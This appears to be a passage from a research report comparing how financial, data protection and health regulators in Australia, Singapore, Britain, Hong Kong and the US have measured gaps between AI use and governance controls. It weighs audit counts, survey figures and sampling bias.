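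Monitoring varied just as much. Most firms monitored their models, but a small number at an early stage with AI tested them only before and during launch, and after that reviewed them only when something triggered a review. Many of the firms that monitored continuously tracked business measures rather than harm to consumers. One firm noticed that a model was underestimating the risk of a group of customers and adjusted it, which raised the prices it offered them. It kept using the adjusted results even though it accepted that some of these customers might qualify for a lower price under other assessments. The firm would count as having a monitoring control, and that control detected an error, but ASIC saw no evidence that the firm had considered how the correction would affect customers.

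No firm appeared to have a specific process for consumers to challenge an AI system's output. Some pointed to their ordinary complaints process, but a customer who doesn't know that AI was involved is unlikely to use it for that purpose.

### A credit model without monitoring

The firm whose model went unmonitored for ten months reported ten AI use cases to ASIC. It had no AI strategy, produced no policies on how staff should design, launch or oversee AI, and had not given any of the ten a risk rating. One use case was a model, built on another company's platform, that predicted whether a borrower would default. Its score was one input into credit decisions and could lead the firm to refuse a loan or lend less.

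About ten months after launch, an internal report told a senior committee that the firm had developed the model with "limited understanding" of the platform, that critical parts of the documentation were missing, that governance was poor, and that there was no monitoring process. The firm could not explain the model's variables or how they affected an applicant's score. The same report described the model as stable but acknowledged that the firm had only a limited ability to monitor it, which left little basis for confidence that it was stable.

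The firm used the model for several more months, then replaced it with a simpler one that it could explain. If monitoring never began on the original model, the firm probably scored credit applicants with an unmonitored model for more than a year. It still planned to expand its use of AI, and told ASIC that it would otherwise fall behind competitors.

ASIC learned all this because it asked for documents. A survey would almost certainly not have revealed that the firm kept the model running even though a senior committee had a written account of the problem.

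ASIC did not test the outcomes of any individual use case, so nobody outside the firm knows whether the model harmed anyone. The scores may have been accurate, or they may have led the firm to reject applicants who would have repaid. To find out, ASIC would have needed the applications, the scores, the repayment records and a way to estimate how the rejected applicants would have behaved. That would take much more work than reading policies, and few regulators could do it for 624 use cases.

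ASIC also described two other firms with models of this type. At one, the outside vendor recalibrated the scores, and the firm noted that there had been no time to test them thoroughly and that it had not documented the effect of the change. The other firm detected unexpected scores in its routine weekly monitoring, traced the cause, and found that the error had not affected customers.

### Missing models, old models and bought-in models

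Some firms needed extra time to list their AI use cases for ASIC, which suspected that they had no single inventory or had recorded their models in several registers. One firm required staff to enter every model in a central register, but found while preparing its answer to ASIC that some models were missing from it.

Firms did not always apply new policies to models already in use. One insurer had introduced a rule requiring staff to consider whether to tell consumers about its use of AI. ASIC asked how it had applied the rule to a model that affected people making insurance claims. The insurer said it had considered disclosure informally when it created the model some years earlier, but had not applied the current policy to existing models. Those models could therefore remain in use indefinitely without being subject to the rule.

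Outside companies had developed the models in 30% of all use cases, but they supplied at least half of the models at 13 of the 23 firms and all of them at four. The overall percentage is lower because the heaviest users of AI, which accounted for most of the use cases, built more of their own models. A typical firm in the sample therefore had to apply its AI controls largely to models that other companies had built.

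That was difficult for firms whose suppliers would not explain their products. One firm, which bought most of its models from vendors, could not identify the technique behind all of them. It told ASIC that vendors hesitated to share more than marketing literature because of their intellectual property. Another firm, by contrast, required its supplier to provide proof of independent validation, validated the model again itself before use, and set up a process to learn of any later changes.

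### APRA's findings at the largest Australian firms

More recently, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises firms' financial soundness, looked closely at a group of large banks, insurers and superannuation (pension) trustees in late 2025. It wrote to every firm it regulates about the weaknesses it had found on 30 April 2026, when the findings were about half a year old.

All the firms APRA (2026) engaged were adopting AI, and many were trialling or introducing it in areas such as software engineering, insurance claims, loan applications and fraud detection. Most recognised that existing prudential standards applied to AI, but few had turned that recognition into working governance. APRA thought firms tended to treat AI as just another technology and so missed problems such as models whose behaviour changes after launch.

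| What APRA observed | What it expects |
|---|---|
| Weak monitoring after launch, with continuous validation at only a few firms | Continuous monitoring, in proportion to how critical the use case is |
| Boards that rely too much on vendors' presentations and summaries | Directors who understand AI well enough to challenge management |
| Access controls that do not yet account for AI agents | Security controls that cover agents and autonomous workflows |
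| Few tested plans for replacing a critical AI provider | A map of the whole AI supply chain, and credible ways to leave a provider |
| Risk and audit teams without the skills or tools to examine AI | Teams that can assess AI systems independently |

The weakness in risk and audit teams may be the most serious, because those teams ought to find an unmonitored model before a regulator does. APRA also criticised firms' model checks, many of which covered a sample or a single point in time. Such checks may be adequate for a fixed formula but can easily miss a model that gets worse between checks.

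APRA was also concerned about staff using AI tools outside the approved controls. In many cases firms relied on telling staff the rules or catching breaches afterwards, instead of blocking the use with technical restrictions. A coverage gap calculated from a register would miss this use, because staff don't register tools they aren't supposed to use.

The letter also covers the separate danger that attackers may use AI against financial firms. APRA mentioned Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of the technology that worried it. A bank with excellent controls on its own AI could still be slow to patch its software against such attacks.

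The two Australian reviews covered different firms and applied different tests, so their results are not directly comparable. ASIC found a lag at two small firms in 2023, and two years later APRA found governance behind AI use among the country's largest firms. ASIC judged how mature each firm's governance was relative to its AI use and to other firms in the sample. APRA seems to have judged whether the controls worked well enough in practice, and several of the firms that ASIC called aligned might well have failed that test in 2023. Some of the apparent sharp decline may still be real, since AI agents had hardly entered finance when ASIC collected its data.

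APRA also did not say how many firms it had engaged, and it wrote of "few", "some" or "many" entities instead of giving counts. Readers therefore can't calculate proportions. If APRA repeats the exercise in 2027 and again finds that few firms validate their models continuously, readers won't know whether anything has improved. APRA's supervisors presumably will, because they have notes on each firm.

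The letter is guidance, and APRA said in its media release that it was not proposing additional requirements at this stage, although it expected firms to make significant improvements. In the letter, however, APRA warned of stronger supervision and, where appropriate, enforcement against firms that fail to control AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity. Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), in *APRA's AI letter*, said the letter set out APRA's first published AI-specific expectations for boards and executives. APRA also said it was finalising a plan for further reviews of individual firms, thematic work, and engagement with AI suppliers. Talking to suppliers directly could help with opaque bought-in models, which each bank otherwise has to investigate separately.

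ASIC sent its own open letter on 8 May 2026. According to the law firm Sparke Helmore's *APRA's call to action on AI governance*, it echoed APRA's view that governance was struggling to keep pace. The letter did not update ASIC's count of firms whose governance lags behind their AI use, and the figures from December 2023 still appear to be the latest that ASIC has published on this.

### Singapore's review of banks

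The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, examined AI at selected banks in mid-2024 and published its observations that December. The review focused on model risk, the risk that a model is wrong or that people rely on it in the wrong way. Banks have managed this risk in their statistical models for decades, so MAS could start from how they had extended those practices to AI rather than from a list of ethical principles.

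The review covered the stages of managing an AI system at a bank. The bank first has to recognise that a system is AI and list it in an inventory. It then rates how much the system matters, typically by its impact on the bank and its customers, its complexity, and how heavily the bank relies on it. The rating determines how strict the later controls are. A high-rated model might need validation by people independent of its developers, while a minor one might need only a review by the developers' colleagues. After launch, the bank monitors the system and controls changes to it.

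This approach makes the rating an important control. If a bank underrates a model, the model will get too little scrutiny even if every later step follows the policy. A reviewer who checks only whether each system received the controls required for its rating will find no gap. MAS's criteria do at least include how much the bank relies on a system, which should catch some simple models that make important decisions with little human involvement.

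MAS found that banks were still at an early stage of using generative AI and mostly used it to assist staff. It published good practices for other financial institutions to consider, but did not name the banks or report how many followed each practice. The paper is therefore a useful description of good controls but gives almost no indication of how common they are.

In November 2025 MAS proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions, not just banks. They cover oversight by boards and senior managers, AI inventories, the rating of each system, and controls from development to retirement. MAS intended firms to apply them in proportion to their size and risk. The consultation ran until 31 January 2026, and MAS proposed a 12-month transition period after issuing the final version, so the guidelines could not take full effect before 2027, about two and a half years after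 MAS examined the banks. Banks that copied the good practices in 2024 would have had working controls long before then, but the others would have had no AI-specific deadline to meet.

### The FCA's good and poor practice

The British counterpart is *AI in financial services*, a collection of examples that the FCA published on 19 October 2026. The examples come from the FCA's supervisory work, its engagement with industry, and its AI Lab. The lab includes AI Live Testing, in which firms try out AI systems in real markets with the FCA's support, and the Supercharged Sandbox, which gives firms computing power and data for experiments.

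The examples fall under three headings, according to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). One is the treatment of customers, especially vulnerable ones, under the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Another is governance and accountability. The third is operational resilience, a firm's ability to keep important services running when something fails.

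One of the dangers the FCA identified was "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). It had raised a related problem in April 2026, when it published the results of its engagement with around 140 financial firms during 2025. In its view, firms find it hard to assess whether their suppliers' use of AI fits their own risk frameworks (MLex, 2026, *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance*). ASIC and APRA found much the same in Australia. Three regulators using different methods all found problems with suppliers, which is decent evidence that these problems are widespread, although only ASIC quantified them.

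Other coverage made stronger claims. Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, presented a media alert reporting that the FCA had found governance lagging behind deployment across financial firms, with weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported lawyers' warnings that the FCA would act on failings it had detected at more than 200 companies.

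Examples can't support a claim about the whole sector. If a supervisor looks at 200 firms and publishes an example of one that launched a customer chatbot without monitoring its answers, the example would read the same whether two firms had done this or 120. Counting the good and poor examples doesn't help either, because an editor chooses them for their usefulness to readers, so ten of each would not mean that half the industry is doing badly.

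The FCA's mixture of sources makes the problem worse because firms volunteer for the AI Lab, while supervisors spend more time on firms that worry them. The collection will therefore contain some of the industry's best practice and some of its worst, in proportions that depend on which firms the FCA happened to examine.

The figure of more than 200 companies is also not enough to establish how common or serious the failings were. Even if every one of those companies had at least one failing, the share would depend on how many firms the FCA had examined. An unclear job description and an unmonitored lending model could each count as one failing, though they differ in seriousness. The FCA regulates tens of thousands of firms and cannot have examined most of them for this purpose.

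The examples are still useful, because a compliance officer at a small insurer can do more with a concrete case of poor monitoring than with a percentage, and the FCA wrote the collection for firms. British figures have to come from the survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, whose counts are based on firms' unverified answers.

### What the reviews led to

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury for waiting to see what happened with AI, arguing that this exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. According to LawFuel, the committee wanted the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year on how existing consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much senior managers must do to assure themselves that their firms' AI is safe. The committee also called for AI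 stress tests, in which regulators and firms would work through a severe failure or market shock.

A stress test would show whether a bank's staff on duty know who is allowed to switch off a faulty AI system, and how long they take to do it. Document reviews can't provide this evidence, although a reviewer can read the bank's plan for switching the system off and confirm that the bank tested it.

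The regulators disputed that they had been passive. The Bank replied that it was already in regular contact with firms, and the Treasury later designated four large technology companies as critical third parties. The FCA had told the committee in 2025 that its approach was technology-neutral and relied on existing rules, according to the law firm BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*. It kept to that position afterwards, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard summed up its stance as no new AI rules, with examples of good and poor practice to come.

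Existing duties already cover AI, and a new rulebook would not by itself add controls to any system. But according to LawFuel's analysis, firms had found it difficult to work out how those duties apply to new and untested uses of AI. A firm that is unsure may delay a useful system or, more worryingly, launch one without knowing whether its controls are sufficient.

The FCA had also launched a review in January of the future of AI in retail finance, led by Sheldon Mills, one of its senior officials. Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes 'landmark' AI review* (2026) reported the result in July and noted that it followed the MPs' criticism. The review made seven recommendations on how the FCA should adapt. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the law firm A&O Shearman expected the FCA to leave the Consumer Duty and the senior managers' regime unchanged, clarify how they apply to autonomous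 AI, and reconsider within three to six months which activities it regulates.

The October examples came out about ten weeks before the committee's deadline. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed on 24 November, with expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The wider audience makes sense if customers start letting a technology company's AI agent choose their savings account, since the bank may have no control over that agent.

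ASIC used its findings to advise the Australian government, which was then considering mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. The government did not adopt them in its National AI Plan of December 2025. Australian financial firms therefore remain under the technology-neutral duties that applied when the lender launched its unmonitored credit model. APRA has since added its own expectations for the firms it supervises.

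British firms can expect closer supervision too. Latham & Watkins advised them to compare each AI use case with the FCA's examples and to be ready to prove that they meet its expectations. Firms that follow this advice will have to list their use cases and provide evidence of the controls on each. If supervisors collected those lists in a common format, the FCA could report counts instead of examples.

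## Audits and compliance checks by data protection authorities

Britain's ICO made 296 recommendations when it audited companies that supply AI recruitment tools. Hong Kong's privacy regulator has carried out three rounds of AI compliance checks, covering 28 organisations in the first round and 60 in each of the next two, and found no breach of the law. The ICO figure counts recommendations and the Hong Kong figure counts breaches, so the difference probably doesn't mean that British recruitment tools are much worse than the AI used in Hong Kong. How much either figure reveals about governance lag depends on what the authority examined and which organisations agreed to take part.

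### What an authority sees by following the data

A data protection authority asks where the personal data in a system came from, what the organisation does with it, who else receives it and when it is deleted. The law requires organisations to document much of this. They need contracts with suppliers that process data for them and, before any high-risk processing, a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which assesses the risks to people and sets out how the organisation will reduce them. An auditor can then compare these documents with the system. For the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), auditors read policies, interviewed privacy and technical staff, and examined design documents and system specifications.

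One company announced that it kept candidates' profiles for a year, but it restarted the year whenever it updated a profile, so it kept most of its database indefinitely. If a survey had asked whether it had a retention period, it could have said yes. Another company's privacy policy referred candidates to the recruiters' policies, which referred them back, and the contracts did not make clear which side had to inform candidates.

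Most of the companies had completed a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before using their tool on personal data, but some did so afterwards or just before the audit. The ICO did not publish the dates needed to calculate this delay in controls. Companies did worse after launch, when they had not regularly reviewed most of the DPIAs or had not clearly recorded any reviews. One company had not reviewed its DPIAs since 2019, despite several significant changes to its tool.

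The authority's powers cover only personal data, so it cannot act on a model that predicts when a train's brakes need replacing, even if the model is dangerously wrong. It can examine accuracy when the output concerns a person, so the ICO could check whether a tool scored candidates correctly. Data protection law can also apply to companies that train AI models on personal data, and South Korea's authority has inspected developers of language models.

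In Hong Kong's 2026 round, 57 organisations used AI, and 24 of them used it to handle personal data. The regulator's figures on impact assessments, AI policies and human oversight cover only those 24, so they don't measure controls at the other 33.

Authorities also choose to narrow the scope of their audits. The ICO's recruitment audits excluded generative AI and tools that process biometric data, such as those that detect emotions in video interviews, because the ICO was examining both in other work.

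### What the ICO found in recruitment tools

The ICO audited the companies between August 2023 and May 2024, with their consent. It did not publish how many it audited or how it chose them. Some of their tools searched databases for possible candidates, some scored CVs, and others assessed people through games, written answers or interviews. The auditors covered the same ten areas at each company, including retention, contracts, transparency, security and bias.

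Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates by protected characteristics such as gender or ethnicity. Several suppliers had copied profiles in bulk from job networking sites and social media, and planned to keep them indefinitely. Others wrongly classed themselves as "processors", which handle data only on a customer's instructions and have fewer legal duties than "controllers". These suppliers were controllers because they decided for themselves how to use the data.

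The findings on bias show that a company can have a control that doesn't work. Many companies applied the four-fifths rule, which requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. New York City's hiring-tool law requires auditors to calculate a similar ratio. But several companies guessed candidates' gender or ethnicity, often from their names, instead of asking them.

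When a company guesses which group people belong to, wrong guesses can hide bias. Suppose a tool selects 50% of one group and 35% of another group of the same size. The ratio of the two rates is 70%, so the tool fails the bias test. If the company puts a random 20% of each group in the wrong category, it will measure rates of 47% and 38%, and the tool will pass with a ratio of 81%. The ICO found that companies generally could not show their guesses were accurate enough to measure bias, and very few had properly assessed the risk.

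### What 296 recommendations can prove

The ICO made 296 recommendations and added 42 advisory notes. Such totals depend on the number of companies, the number of areas examined and how minor a fault the auditor will record. The ICO has not published the number of companies, so outsiders can't calculate the average per company. It would be about 30 recommendations, or three per area, if there were ten companies, and about ten, or one per area, if there were 30.

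A single practice can also lead to several recommendations. A company that guesses ethnicity from names might need to find a lawful basis for doing so, tell candidates, collect better data for its bias tests and rewrite its DPIA. The ICO made recommendations both to correct possible breaches and to promote good practice, so the total includes improvements the law may not require.

The list of recommendations is therefore long at least partly because the auditor was thorough. The faults the ICO described are better evidence of a lag, especially the lack of regular DPIA reviews after launch, because when a tool changes and its risk assessment doesn't, one of its controls is out of date. The lag was real at these companies, but the number of recommendations doesn't show how large it was. Severity ratings would help. On the ICO's audit scale, "very limited assurance" means a substantial risk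 of non-compliance and a need for immediate action. The number of recruitment companies in that category would be more useful than the total of 296 recommendations.

The acceptance rate is even less informative. Companies accepted 97% of the recommendations in full and the other 3%, about nine, in part. Companies that have agreed to an audit are likely to agree with the auditor, and it is easy to accept a recommendation before doing the work.

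In its press release, the ICO (2024) said it had gone back to the organisations and confirmed that they had implemented its recommended actions, but one audited company quoted in the release said it was still working on the agreed actions. In its full report, the ICO said only that it had followed up with certain organisations that had significant outstanding risks, and confirmed that they "had undertaken work towards implementing the recommendations". The full report is probably more accurate, and if so, nobody has published the share of recommendations that companies completed.

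### Companies that agree to an audit

Companies with weak controls can avoid a voluntary audit as easily as a voluntary survey. Suppose 50 of 100 suppliers are well run and lack a given control on 20% of their systems, while the other 50 lack it on 60%. The average gap is 40%. If 20 of the well-run suppliers agree to an audit but only five of the others do, the auditor will find an average gap of 28%, even if every audit is accurate.

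Companies that expect good results also have a commercial reason to take part, because they can advertise those results. In Sapia.ai's *ICO Recommendations for AI Tools in Recruitment*, one supplier said it was proud to have contributed to the audits and had implemented all the recommendations specific to its platform. A company with worse results would be less likely to advertise them.

The ICO's findings probably understate the problems among suppliers in general, which makes the indefinite retention and the filters on protected characteristics more worrying. The findings could overstate them if companies volunteer because they want help with problems they already suspect. Participants rated the audits 9.7 out of ten for improving their understanding of the key privacy risks in their own tools, so some presumably had a lot to learn. But companies that want help are still likely to be more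 conscientious than those that avoid the subject.

The ICO defends its approach by arguing that consent and confidentiality make organisations more candid. When someone made an information request for the 42 advisory notes, the ICO withheld part of the information (*IC-343033-J1V7*, 2024). It argued that disclosing details of companies in a voluntary audit could put similar future work at risk and make organisations that would otherwise be "open and candid" reluctant to engage. In June 2026, the ICO again withheld part of its answer to an information request, which included questions about its work on these audits (*IC-520660-G9P6*, 2026).

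A company might well hesitate to show an auditor how its deletion timer really worked if the details would appear publicly under its name. That is a reason to protect companies' identities, but it doesn't answer the concern about selection bias. The ICO could publish how many companies it invited and how many refused without naming any of them, and readers could then judge how serious the bias is likely to be.

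### The employers that use the tools

The ICO reduced this problem in its next review by choosing the organisations itself. That review, *Recruitment rewired*, covers employers that use automated hiring tools and came out on 31 March 2026 (Kingsley Napley, *Recruitment Rewired*, 2026). The ICO describes it as the result of voluntary engagement rather than an audit or investigation.

ICO staff looked for likely users by searching the web and reading customer stories on more than ten suppliers' websites, according to the review's *Introduction*. They then checked the employers' privacy notices and careers pages, and chose employers to cover a range of sectors, tools and stages of recruitment. They contacted 37 employers, held online meetings with 16 and corresponded with 21, so every employer appears to have replied. Replying was voluntary, but the ICO reserved the right to act if it found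 serious non-compliance. Some employers demonstrated their tools, and the ICO received DPIAs and records of data processing.

The main question was whether a person or a machine was making the decisions. When an organisation makes a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement, UK law gives that person extra protections, including the right to challenge the decision and ask for a person to intervene. Most of the employers thought these rules were unlikely to apply to them, but the ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 (43%) were probably making such decisions.

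The ICO deliberately looked for employers that seemed to be automating, so its finding isn't an estimate for British employers as a whole. It does suggest that employers' own answers about whether they make automated decisions are unreliable. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, employers that did not think they were making such decisions had therefore not put the required safeguards in place. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a recruitment decision, which the ICO considered a good basis to build on.

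One of the ICO's examples shows why human involvement tends to decline. A company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 jobs and uses an automated assessment to reduce the number. Reviewing each of the 9,900 rejections for five minutes would take one person about 20 weeks full time, and the company would lose much of the efficiency it bought the tool for.

This finding also makes the 2024 audits somewhat less reassuring. One supplier had launched its tool without a formal accuracy test, arguing that it was "at least better than random". The ICO noted that the tool gave only indicative grades to human recruiters, and said this standard would usually be too low for a tool that made decisions by itself. The suppliers had designed all the audited tools to support human decisions. The 37 employers may not have used those tools, but an auditor who examines only the supplier can't know whether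 its customers keep a person involved.

All 16 employers agreed to act on the ICO's recommendations. According to the ICO's *Next steps*, the regulator gave employers a deadline for improvements and has asked the 16 for further information to show what they have done. The review did not cover outcomes, so we can't tell from it whether any candidate was unfairly denied a job.

### Three rounds of checks in Hong Kong

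Hong Kong's Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD) has repeated its compliance checks, which the ICO has not done with its recruitment audits. The PCPD's *Implications of the Development or Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers the first round, from August 2023 to February 2024. The second began in February 2025, and the PCPD published the results that May in *The Privacy Commissioner’s Office has Completed Compliance Checks on 60 Organisations* (2025). The latest began in January 2026, and the PCPD (2026) published the results on 19 May under almost the same title. The observation delay was under five months, compared with six to 15 months for the ICO's audits of suppliers.

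The organisations included banks, schools, medical services, shops and government departments.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations checked | 28 | 60 | 60 |
| Used AI | 21 (75%) | 48 (80%) | 57 (95%) |
| Handled personal data with AI (share of AI users) | 10 (48%) | 24 (50%) | 24 (42%) |
| *Of those handling personal data with AI:* | | | |
| Privacy impact assessment | 8 (80%) | 20 (83%) | 19 (79%) |
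| AI policy | – | 15 (63%) | 12 (50%) |
| Data breach response plan | – | 22 (92%) | 22 (92%) |
| Breach plan that covers AI incidents | – | 7 (29%) | 9 (38%) |
| Board-level discussion of AI | – | 19 (79%) | 13 (54%) |
| Regular audits or independent assessments | – | 11 (46%) | 15 (63%) |

The PCPD gives higher shares for breach plans that cover AI, 32% and 41%, because it divides by the 22 organisations with a breach plan. Dividing by all 24 is more useful here because it gives the share of organisations that are prepared. The 2024 count of ten includes only organisations that collected personal data through AI, while the later counts of 24 also include some that only used such data.

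The PCPD found no contravention in 2026, although half of the 24 organisations had no AI policy. It checked both compliance with Hong Kong's privacy law and adoption of its own recommended practices, and an organisation can ignore a recommendation without breaking the law. Three rounds without a contravention therefore do not rule out a considerable governance lag. The PCPD also did not explain in its 2026 report how far it had verified what organisations told it, for instance about the pre-launch testing reported for 23 of the 24.

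In the 2026 results, the lag was clearest for generative AI. All 24 organisations let employees use it at work, but only 17 had internal rules for its use. Of the other seven (29%), five planned to write rules.

### Whether the rounds form a trend

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Hong Kong Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data Completes its 2026 AI Compliance* (2026) treats the changes since 2025 as evidence of where Hong Kong businesses are heading. It calls the fall in AI policies and board discussions a "concerning trend" and sees a deliberate move towards using less personal data. The firm was right to draw attention to the two falls, because the PCPD reported them in an annex but left them out of its closing table, which compares the two years on 11 other measures.

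But the groups are too small and too different to establish a trend in controls. Each of the 24 organisations accounts for about four percentage points, so the 13-point fall in AI policies represents three organisations. If both groups had been random samples, chance could easily explain that fall, but it would be a less convincing explanation for the fall in board discussions from 19 to 13.

The groups were not random samples and did not consist of the same organisations. In 2026 the PCPD added five sectors, including accounting and logistics, which supplied 13 of the 60 organisations. The new group also had fewer organisations with at least 100 employees (38, down from 43). Small organisations are less likely to have formal policies or a board that discusses software, so the choice of organisations may explain some of the decline.

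The number of organisations handling personal data with AI was 24 in both years. Their share of AI users fell from 50% to 42% only because the number of AI users rose from 48 to 57.

The number of organisations that retained personal data collected through AI fell from 19 in 2025 to seven in 2026, a drop that is hard to attribute to chance. But only 11 of the 24 organisations checked in 2026 collected personal data through AI, whereas at least 19 must have done so in 2025, since that many retained it. Much of the fall therefore comes from fewer organisations collecting such data, and the PCPD's figures don't show whether organisations stopped collecting it or the PCPD happened to check different ones.

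AI use has probably grown, since the rise from 80% to 95% is larger than chance would normally produce and fits what financial regulators have found. It is harder to tell whether controls kept up, because the PCPD reported AI policies only for organisations that used AI to handle personal data. Among all AI users, the share with a policy could have been anywhere from 31% to 81% in 2025 and from 21% to 79% in 2026, depending on how many of the omitted organisations had one.

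The PCPD described the results on AI policies as similar to the previous year's. It counted organisations that had a policy together with those that only planned to write one, which gives 22 in both years. But a plan is not a control, and in 2026 more of the 22 had only a plan. The 2026 figures also don't show whether the seven organisations that said in 2025 they were going to write an AI policy did so. Checking the same organisations again would show this.

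## Surveys and regulatory checks in health care

Financial supervisors have reviewed firms' AI controls across whole sectors, but similar reviews of hospitals are rare. The broadest figures come from an American survey in which hospitals describe their own practice. Health regulators have mostly examined products and their suppliers. Australia's regulator recently found that most of the popular AI note-taking tools it reviewed were probably medical devices.

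### Who knows which AI a hospital uses

A bank's supervisor can ask the bank to list every model it runs, but a device regulator's file on a product doesn't show which hospitals bought it or which version they run. Inspectorates visit hospitals, but each visit also has to cover staffing, hygiene, medicines and much else. In the Netherlands one body, the Health and Youth Care Inspectorate, oversees both devices and hospitals, which should make it easier to follow a product from its maker to the hospitals that use it.

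Much of the AI in hospitals also falls outside device law. Among American hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 67% used it for scheduling and 61% for billing (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*). A register of approved devices would probably not include a model that predicts missed appointments. Such a model can still harm people, for instance if a clinic double-books the slots of patients who then turn up.

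The split between device regulators and inspectorates probably helps explain why there are so few sector-wide reviews. To measure the coverage gap in hospitals, a regulator would need authority over the hospitals, a list of their AI systems and people who understand the software, and few health regulators have all three. The survey of American health insurers doesn't help much here because it doesn't cover care providers.

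*Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems* (2025), a survey of national policy by the World Health Organization's European office, covers 50 of the 53 countries in its region. Nearly two-thirds of them already used AI to assist diagnosis, but only four had a national AI strategy specifically for health. Fewer than one in ten had liability standards for health AI, which settle who is responsible when a system causes harm. Legal uncertainty was the most common barrier to adoption, reported by 86% of countries.

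These figures are evidence that law lags behind technology, which is known as the pacing problem, but they may overstate the lag. A country without a health AI strategy can still have device, privacy and negligence laws that apply to AI, and many of the 50 countries belong to the European Union and share its rules. The survey also gives a very small country the same weight as Germany. Because it covers national rules, it can't show whether hospitals control their AI.

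### What American hospitals reported

The American Hospital Association invites the chief executive of every US hospital, including non-members, to take part in its information technology survey. It asks that the person who knows most about the hospital's health IT complete it. The federal health IT office pays for the survey and analyses the results, but it does not license hospitals and can't make them reply.

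The newest published figures on how hospitals evaluate their models come from the 2024 edition, which ran from April to September. Chang and colleagues counted 2,253 responses from non-federal acute care hospitals, a response rate of 51%, down from 58% in 2023. Because the association knows which hospitals exist, the analysts could weight the answers to adjust for differences in size, ownership, location and several other characteristics between hospitals that replied and those that didn't. The Bank of England and the FCA could not easily do this for a survey open to all firms. But weighting can't correct for differences that don't appear in the records, such as how conscientious a hospital's IT chief is.

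Of the 2,080 hospitals that gave a usable answer, 71% had predictive AI in their electronic health record system, up from 66% a year earlier. Predictive AI here means any statistical or machine-learning model that classifies patients or gives them a risk score, such as their chance of returning to hospital within a month. The definition is broad enough to include formulas that intensive care units have used for decades.

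The survey then asked what share of these models the hospital had evaluated with its own data or its health system's. Hospitals could answer all, most, some, few, none or "don't know". This is a better question than most financial regulators have asked, because it measures the share of models checked.

| What hospitals evaluated, 2024 | All or most models | Some or few | None | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
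| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 3% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 5% | 21% |
| Performance or impact after launch | 58% | 20% | 3% | 18% |

The "none" column was calculated by subtracting the other answers, so rounding may have shifted it by a point. Very few hospitals said they did no evaluation. Far more didn't know whether they did any, even though the survey was meant for the person best informed about the hospital's technology. Some of these hospitals may have a clinical department that checks its models without telling the IT office, and others may have no checks at all.

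The answers give rough limits for the coverage gap after launch. The gap is largest if the 58% of hospitals in the first column evaluate barely more than half their models and all the others evaluate almost none. The average hospital then covers about 29% of its models, which leaves a gap of 71%. The gap is smallest if the 58% evaluate every model, those that answered "some" or "few" evaluate half, and those that didn't know evaluate everything. Average coverage is then 58 + 10 + 18, or 86%, which leaves a gap of 14%. The true gap could be anywhere between 14% and 71%. The surveys of British banks don't support even an estimate this rough.

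A hospital could also give the best answer without continuous monitoring, because the question combined "evaluation or monitoring" after launch. A single study done two years before the survey would count. The survey also did not ask for dates, so the delay between AI use and controls remains unknown.

Among hospitals that use predictive AI, 62% of those in a larger system reported evaluating all or most of their models after launch, compared with 38% of independent hospitals. But system members were also far more likely to use predictive AI, at 86% compared with 37%. Multiplied together, these figures suggest that about 33% of all system members use predictive AI without reporting that they evaluate most of it after launch, compared with about 23% of independent hospitals. A possible lag is therefore more common among system members, because more of them use the technology.

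The gap in accuracy checks between system members and independent hospitals widened between 2023 and 2024. The share that checked all or most models rose from 66% to 76% among system members and fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals. A system can evaluate a model once and share the results with dozens of members, while an independent hospital has to find its own statisticians.

That sharing also makes the sample less informative than it looks. For-profit hospitals reported 83% for accuracy, 83% for bias and 81% after launch, and in 2023 they reported 85% for both accuracy and bias. The figures may be this close because a few head offices each answered for many hospitals. If so, one executive who read the question optimistically could shift the result for the whole group.

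### One survey, two figures for bias testing

Nong and colleagues used the 2023 edition of the same survey for a study published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reported their findings that 65% of hospitals used predictive models and that, of those, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias. The University of Minnesota's *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025) also reported that fewer than half of these hospitals had evaluated their tools for bias.

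Chang and colleagues put the share of hospitals that checked for bias in 2023 at 73%, compared with 44% in the federal analysis. Both figures come from the same hospitals' answers, and they probably differ because the cut-offs differ. In the federal analysis, 44% of hospitals had checked all or most of their models for bias and another 29% had checked some or few. A reader who sees only one of the figures may overestimate how many hospitals test nothing or how many test everything.

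The same choice affects the trend. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that checked any models for bias rose from 73% to 74%, while the share that checked all or most of their models rose from 44% to 57%. It seems that hospitals already doing some testing extended it to more models, but few new hospitals started. A yes-or-no question would not have shown this improvement.

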